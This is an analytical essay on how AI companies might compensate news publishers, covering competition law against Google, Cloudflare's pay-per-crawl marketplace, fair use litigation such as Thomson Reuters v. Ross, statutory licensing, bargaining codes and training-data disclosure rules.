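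The International Center for Law and Economics argues in a 2026 white paper that these authorities are using the wrong law, and that disputes over payment belong mainly to copyright and licensing. It says competition law cannot guarantee payment whenever an AI summary reduces a publisher's traffic. If a small AI company summarized the school board story, the newspaper would lose the same reader, but there would be no dominant firm to pursue. The center sees a stronger antitrust concern in competition among AI providers, because Google can build its own summaries into a search engine that dominates the market.

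ICLE is right that a monopoly ruling against Google would not require Perplexity to pay anyone. But its argument is less persuasive against the British opt-out. Google could make a newspaper's place in search results depend on allowing AI use only because it dominates search, and a small AI company could not make that threat. Competition law seems a reasonable way to stop Google from imposing that condition, even if another law has to set the price. ICLE also warned the CMA that Google would need consent for uses that its AI rivals could make under ordinary copyright law alone. This is a real disadvantage for Google, though its rivals do not have the same power over publishers.

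Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help* criticizes the British approach from the opposite direction. It suggests that regulators should ask whether Google should be allowed to place AI Overviews above the sites they draw on at all. It also raises concerns about making Google pay license fees, since publishers would still lose their traffic and might come to depend on Google for funding. If that happened, regulators would have created a clear example of the double bind Radsch describes.

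### Cloudflare's tollbooth

Outside Google's search engine, publishers have more ways to refuse. The oldest is robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may copy, but compliance is voluntary. According to the institute's press release for *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, the rate at which AI bots bypass such restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% "in the past six months." The release gives no source or dates for these figures, so they are weak evidence of a recent surge. Radsch also points to a loophole that may matter more as AI agents spread. AI companies argue that an agent fetching a page does not have to obey robots.txt because it is acting for a particular user.

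Cloudflare, which handles about 20% of web traffic, can enforce a publisher's refusal to let AI companies crawl its site. Requests to the sites Cloudflare protects pass through its network, so it can block crawlers before they reach the page. Radsch examines Cloudflare's system in *AI and the Future of Independent Journalism*, a May 2026 white paper for the Washington Monthly.

In the summer of 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner gave permission. It also introduced cryptographic verification of who operates a bot, so that an impostor cannot get in by using a trusted bot's name. In September it added a way for publishers to state what a crawler may do with their pages, such as allowing search indexing but not AI training. These instructions work only if the operator is honest about each crawler's purpose and uses a separate crawler for each one.

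Pay per crawl lets a publisher set the price an AI company must pay before its crawler can copy a page. Cloudflare bills the AI company and passes the money to the publisher. The service was still a trial for selected publishers when Radsch wrote. It charges for access, whether or not the AI company uses the article. Access is simple to measure, but the charge doesn't reflect how much an answer relies on the reporting.

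Radsch reports that Cloudflare "appears set to take 30 percent" of what publishers earn this way, on top of its usual fees. Her sources are two unnamed people with direct knowledge and remarks that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, made on a podcast. A Cloudflare spokesperson would not disclose the rate, so the figure is a plausible report of what the company intended rather than a published price. That rate would reduce the $50 that the school board story might earn in a year to $35.

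Radsch compares the 30% rate with the commissions of the Apple and Google app stores, which courts have examined as possible abuses of monopoly power. The comparison shows how much a gatekeeper can charge, but a high rate does not prove that a company is a gatekeeper. The startup ProRata keeps 50%, while TollBit charges publishers nothing. ProRata also runs the AI product that would earn the money, so its half covers more than handling a transaction. A marketplace that is free for publishers may charge AI companies, which would leave those companies with less to spend on news. The rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing what both publishers and AI companies pay.

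Her view of these marketplaces has become more cautious. In *Adaptive partnerships in the AI data marketplace*, a prediction for 2025, Radsch expected competition among startups to give publishers "lots of opportunities" to experiment. By May 2026 she described a market dominated by large technology companies, in which startups might struggle to raise money or end up selling themselves to the firms they were meant to protect publishers from. She still welcomes Cloudflare's tools, but she objects that a private company, answerable to no public body, now sets the rules for who can reach a large part of the web.

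### Rules for marketplaces, and whether competition could replace them

Radsch wants governments to regulate the marketplaces before any of them becomes the default. Operators could not discriminate against publishers or small AI developers, or retaliate against those who complained or went elsewhere. They would have to publish their criteria for verifying bots, their conditions for taking part and how they divide revenue. Open technical standards would let publishers move between marketplaces without rebuilding their sites. AI companies would have to identify their crawlers, obey publishers' machine-readable instructions and keep auditable records. Competition authorities would watch for exclusive contracts and marketplace owners that favor their own businesses.

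Disclosure is the easiest of these to justify, since it would at least reveal what Cloudflare charges. In her Brookings essay, Radsch also asks for mandatory transparency about the terms of private deals. If prices were published, publishers would learn what to ask for, but each AI company would also learn how little its rivals pay. With only a few large buyers, that could hold prices down. Giving the full terms to a regulator and publishing only averages would reduce this risk.

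Competition may give publishers some of the protection that Radsch wants from regulation. Microsoft has launched its marketplace, Amazon has entered the business, and ProRata has signed a Danish collective that represents 99% of the country's publishers. Radsch answers that rivalry among large firms has not protected sellers before: Google competes with Facebook for advertising, and Spotify with Apple in music, yet publishers and musicians still do badly. But a newspaper can license the same article through Cloudflare, Microsoft and TollBit on the same day, whereas it can sell an ad slot only once. If one of these marketplaces raises its commission, the newspaper can steer buyers to another.

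This works only if a buyer from one marketplace can get through another company's access controls. Suppose a newspaper uses Cloudflare for security and sells an article through TollBit. Cloudflare's system still has to recognize the buyer's crawler and let it through. Cloudflare could make that slow or difficult, or keep its best verification tools for its own customers. Radsch does not show that it has done so, but her proposals for open standards and equal treatment address this risk. They would be much easier to adopt now than after publishers had built their businesses around one system.

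Competition among marketplaces could push Cloudflare's commission from 30% to 10%, and the newspaper would then earn $45 a year from the school board story instead of $35. But more marketplaces would not produce more buyers. Raising the $50 that AI companies pay for the story would take either more of them competing for local news or some way to make the existing ones pay more.

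## The legal rights and payments Radsch proposes

Radsch wants the law to put pressure on AI companies where the market has not. She asks courts to enforce copyright against them, Congress to create a statutory license, and states to let publishers bargain together. She also wants disclosure rules so that publishers know when an AI company has used their work.

### Fair use and the licensing market

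In the United States, fair use lets people copy protected work without permission or payment in some circumstances. Courts weigh four factors, which Klehr's *A Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense* lists as the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its value or potential market. AI companies say training is fair because a model learns from articles instead of republishing them. Radsch thinks they lose on purpose, the nature of the work, and market effect. Her claim about the nature of the work is doubtful for news, since courts protect factual writing less than fiction.

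Her main argument concerns the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Thousands of publishers now offer their work through AI marketplaces, so a company that copies without paying deprives them of a sale. When she explained this to The Capitol Forum, she treated the absence of a market as a requirement for fair use, but market harm is only one of four factors. The argument can also become circular, because every unlicensed use costs the owner a fee it might have charged. If courts always counted that fee, the fourth factor would always favor the owner.

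In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco refused to count lost fees for AI training as harm to authors. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown too little harm. He suggested that authors could often win by proving that AI-generated works would flood their market, a theory known as market dilution.

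In 2025, a trial judge in Delaware rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defense, partly because the AI company's copying harmed Thomson Reuters' right to sell its data for training, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for court opinions.

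The Third Circuit upheld that decision on September 29, 2026, in the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its headnotes for a very similar purpose. But Ross's product was not generative and only returned passages from court opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the ruling that Ross competed with the copyright owner more directly than the defendants in the big generative AI cases do. The decision should therefore help a newspaper more against a product that answers questions about recent news than against AI training in general.

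The case that matters most to news publishers was still undecided in mid-November 2026. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is handling about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including the New York Times's. Both sides have asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and he has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US government and Public Knowledge support OpenAI. Public Knowledge shares Radsch's worries about Google's ad tech but not her view of copyright. In its *Senate Judiciary Committee Letter on Oversight of AI*, written for the 2024 Senate hearing, it urged Congress to find multiple solutions to the news crisis and support new business models.

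Stein has reason to take Radsch's licensing argument more seriously than the California judges did. In 1994 the appeals court above him ruled that Texaco's photocopying of journal articles was not fair use, partly because a clearinghouse already sold licenses for such copies. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report, saying that unlicensed training is harder to defend where licenses are available. Radsch described the report as finding that taking everyone's data "really isn't fair use," but the Office's position was more qualified, and it accepted that some training would be fair use.

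Stein could also treat training and retrieval differently. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The news publishers argue that neither is fair use. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. That figure helps OpenAI rebut the charge that ChatGPT republishes articles, but not Radsch's complaint that a good summary can replace a visit to the publisher's site as well as a copy can.

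### Does every answer infringe again?

A copyright owner has three years to sue, and developers trained many early models before 2023. Radsch suggested to The Capitol Forum that another violation occurs when a retrieval system uses the underlying model to write an answer. If so, an AI company could not escape liability for old training by waiting for the deadline to pass.

American law gives each new infringement its own three-year period for suing, but running a model infringes only if doing so copies or otherwise exploits protected work. Radsch's theory therefore works best if the model itself contains the articles in some legally meaningful sense. European courts reached different results on this question in November 2025. The High Court in London found that Stability AI's image model did not store the photographs used to train it and so was not an infringing copy. A week later, a Munich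 court ruled for the German music society GEMA, finding that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorizing them.

The theory would be little help with the school board story, because a model probably saw it once and did not memorize it. A model is more likely to have memorized a widely reprinted article. Publishers also do not need the theory for retrieval, because a system makes a new copy when it fetches an article. Either way, an American newspaper must register its work with the Copyright Office before it can sue, which adds work for a very small newsroom.

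### Paying for facts

Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts. Radsch objects that many facts "do not exist before they are observed and reported by journalists," and that sending someone to Gaza or Ukraine is expensive and sometimes deadly. She adds that journalism contains analysis and storytelling, which copyright does protect.

In a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court held that effort and expense do not create a copyright without some originality. An AI company may therefore report in its own words that a school board voted to close a school, even though finding that out was the expensive part of the journalist's work. It is still disputed whether the company could legally copy the article to get that fact.

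Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, defended the freedom to reuse facts at the same Senate hearing for which Radsch wrote her submission. In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024), he argued that journalists constantly learn from and repurpose one another's reporting, and asked whether AI should have the same right to read and learn. He pointed out that federal law let early American newspapers mail each other copies for free so that editors could reprint them, and that copyright law did not cover newspapers until 1909. When radio arrived, publishers pressured broadcasters into agreeing to only two news updates a day.

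Radsch replies that an AI system is not a person reading. Its owner pays for chips, energy, land and engineers, and treats other people's writing as the one free input. This is a fair answer to the analogy, but it does not justify ownership of facts. A newspaper that owned the result of the vote could stop a rival from reporting it. The Supreme Court provided a narrower remedy in 1918, when it stopped a wire service from selling the Associated Press's fresh news as its own. Little of this "hot news" doctrine survives, and Jarvis opposes reviving it. But it fits Radsch's argument about cost better than copyright does, because it protected an expensive report for its first few hours without giving anyone permanent control of the facts.

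### What European law allows

Radsch often presents other countries' copyright laws as stricter than America's. She told The Capitol Forum, incorrectly, that the European Union's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, "does not allow for commercial use." Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive permits mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, if the miner has lawful access and the copyright owner has not reserved its rights. For work publicly available online, the owner can reserve them in a machine-readable form. Radsch may have been thinking of Article 3, which covers scientific research by universities, libraries and similar bodies.

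European publishers can still opt out of commercial data mining, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. In her Senate submission, Radsch argued that opt-outs put the burden on publishers and that removing journalism from models would make them less reliable. She wanted companies to track the protected work they use and either license it or pay for it.

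She also asked Congress not to grant copyright to AI output because she thought doing so would entrench the largest companies. American law already largely withholds it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, though people can still hold copyright in what they contribute to a work made with AI.

### A license set by law

A statutory license lets anyone use a work on terms that the law sets. In the United States, a band can record its own version of a released song without asking the songwriter, as long as it pays a regulated royalty. A similar license covers streaming services, which pay a central body that distributes the money to songwriters and music publishers. Radsch wants something like this for AI because thousands of publishers cannot each negotiate with every developer.

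In radio, her other example, stations buy blanket licenses from collectives such as ASCAP, which songwriters choose to join. Songwriters consent once, when they join, whereas a statutory license requires no consent from the owner.

Radsch demands that AI companies ask before using publishers' work, but the statutory license she prefers would leave publishers to opt out. This conflict is smaller if she mainly objects to unpaid use. At present, a newspaper that does nothing may have its work copied for free. Under her license, it would at least be paid, and publishers could still refuse.

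The right to leave creates a different problem, because publishers with the most valuable work would have the strongest reason to use it. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 publishers, wants licensing left mainly to the market. Its president, Coffey (2024), told the Senate in *Statement of Danielle Coffey* that market licensing could include voluntary collectives but that government regulation should not be the first resort. If the large publishers left, the license would mostly cover the publishers AI companies least need to pay, and the official rate might be low.

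Only Congress could create such a license in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides state law. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a stricter version, a mandatory license for AI training that would give creators royalties but no right to withhold their work.

Radsch also worries that payment could shut out small AI companies. For example, Thomson Reuters refused the startup Ross a license, then won a copyright case against it, and Ross is now defunct. Jarvis similarly warned that large publishers could use copyright to disadvantage new competitors.

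Radsch's answer is a size threshold like the EU's, which covers online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the bloc. If the threshold counted only the developer's own users, Google or Microsoft could avoid it by renting a model from an exempt lab. It would be better to apply the threshold to whichever company delivers the answers to the public. Small labs would then have time to grow, though publishers would get less money from them.

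### Bargaining codes

A news media bargaining code makes large platforms negotiate with publishers, usually with arbitration if talks fail. Australia's 2021 code uses final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one figure and the arbitrators normally have to choose one of the two. A publisher that asks for too much, or a platform that offers too little, risks having to accept the other side's figure.

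Publishers and Google could begin with very different positions. Radsch told the Senate about a study for the Swiss publishers' association that put fair payment at about 40% of Google's search revenue, or $176 million a year in Switzerland. Google could answer that it already compensates publishers by sending them readers. An arbitrator who had to choose between those positions would probably reject 40%, so the publishers would do better to ask for less.

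Australia is Radsch's main evidence that codes work. In *Testimony to the California Senate Judiciary Committee*, Radsch (2023) said that Google and Meta had paid Australian publishers more than $200 million and that the money had created hundreds of journalism jobs. She also cited a 46% rise in job advertisements, which is weaker evidence because the Australian economy was recovering from the pandemic. Google and Meta paid because the government might apply the code to them, although it had not formally applied it to any platform.

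Despite that threat, Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its Australian deals. In 2025, Radsch still gave Oregon legislators an estimate of A$220 million a year in testimony supporting a bill, SB 686. (Her letter is dated 2024 but cites court rulings from April 2025.) She did tell them that Australia was looking for ways to stop platforms from withdrawing. In December 2024, its government had proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers.

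Canada's 2023 law had a more mixed result. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram. Radsch told Oregon that Canadian journalism lost 11 million views a day as a result. Jarvis said publishers had lost up to a third of their traffic while Facebook lost none, and concluded that the links had been worth more to the publishers than to Meta.

Radsch describes Meta's withdrawal as retaliation, but it also shows how little Facebook depended on news. Google had also tested blocking news but then negotiated, and she thinks this was probably because search is less useful without news. AI companies that answer questions about current events are closer to Google's position than to Facebook's, but they could still replace Canadian newspapers with broadcasters or official websites.

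Radsch suggested that Oregon look to cable television's "must-carry" rules, which protect local stations, for a way to stop platforms from withdrawing. The comparison is of limited help because Radsch wants publishers to be able to insist on both carriage and payment, while an American commercial station has to choose. It can demand carriage without payment, or demand payment and risk being dropped. Oregon legislators had also raised constitutional concerns about such a rule, and Jarvis argues that making a platform carry news is compelled speech.

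In her Senate submission, Radsch also drew on her research in South Africa, from which she concluded that publishers need a regulated way to hold informed negotiations with platforms. She wanted this to cover AI companies too. Her center had submitted comments to South Africa's competition authority. In Oregon she said the authority had found that Google and Meta harmed publishers, but her source was a provisional report. The inquiry's final report, in November 2025, included a Google funding package worth R688 million over five years. This funding came through a competition inquiry rather than a bargaining code.

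American bills have not gone as far. Radsch said in May 2026 that there had been attempts to allow collective bargaining through the federal Journalism Competition and Preservation Act and through bills in California and Oregon. California lawmakers dropped their bill in 2024 after Google and the state agreed to fund journalism instead. Radsch told Oregon lawmakers that Google had spent more than $10 million in a single quarter to defeat the California bill.

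All these plans let competing publishers agree on a price, which antitrust law normally treats as a cartel. Radsch justifies this by arguing that publishers face a few enormous buyers and cannot get a fair price alone. This argument is persuasive for Google but not for every AI company. A collective as broad as Denmark's could be far more powerful than a startup that needs local news. An exemption should cover only talks with the largest companies, and publishers should still compete for readers and advertisers. Arbitration would also help, because publishers could settle a dispute without jointly refusing to sell.

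A collective can still favor its biggest members. Radsch agrees with small publishers that they would get little if payments were based on clicks, and she wants payments to reflect what news adds to the whole product. She also sees no harm in large publishers benefiting, since they employ thousands of people and pay for expensive investigations. Jarvis is less sympathetic to large publishers because, he says, hedge funds control many of the old newspaper chains and will not invest in news.

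### Source labels, crawler identification and audit logs

Publishers cannot bargain well when they don't know how their work is being used. Radsch asked the Senate to require "nutrition labels" listing the sources behind every generative AI model, with outside reviewers to check compliance. She has since called for "know your bot" laws that would require crawlers to disclose who operates them and what they are doing. Audit logs would also record which pages a company copied and which ones it used in its answers.

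The log would be the most useful of these to the small-town newspaper because it could show that an AI product had used the school board story 10,000 times. A label might show only that the newspaper's website was somewhere in the training data, which would be little help in working out what it was owed. Companies will object that such records reveal trade secrets and invite lawsuits. An independent auditor could check confidential logs and give each publisher only its own totals. Coffey told the Senate that the incentives to avoid disclosure are too strong for self-regulation to work.

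Governments have gone further in enacting source labels than any other part of this plan. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required a more general summary, which must include whether the data contains copyrighted work. Neither law requires a company to log which articles its answers use.

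In the European summary, developers must list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller developers can list fewer, which is close to the size threshold Radsch wants. A national newspaper with a large archive will probably appear on such a list, but a small-town paper may not, even if the model trained on every story it ever published.
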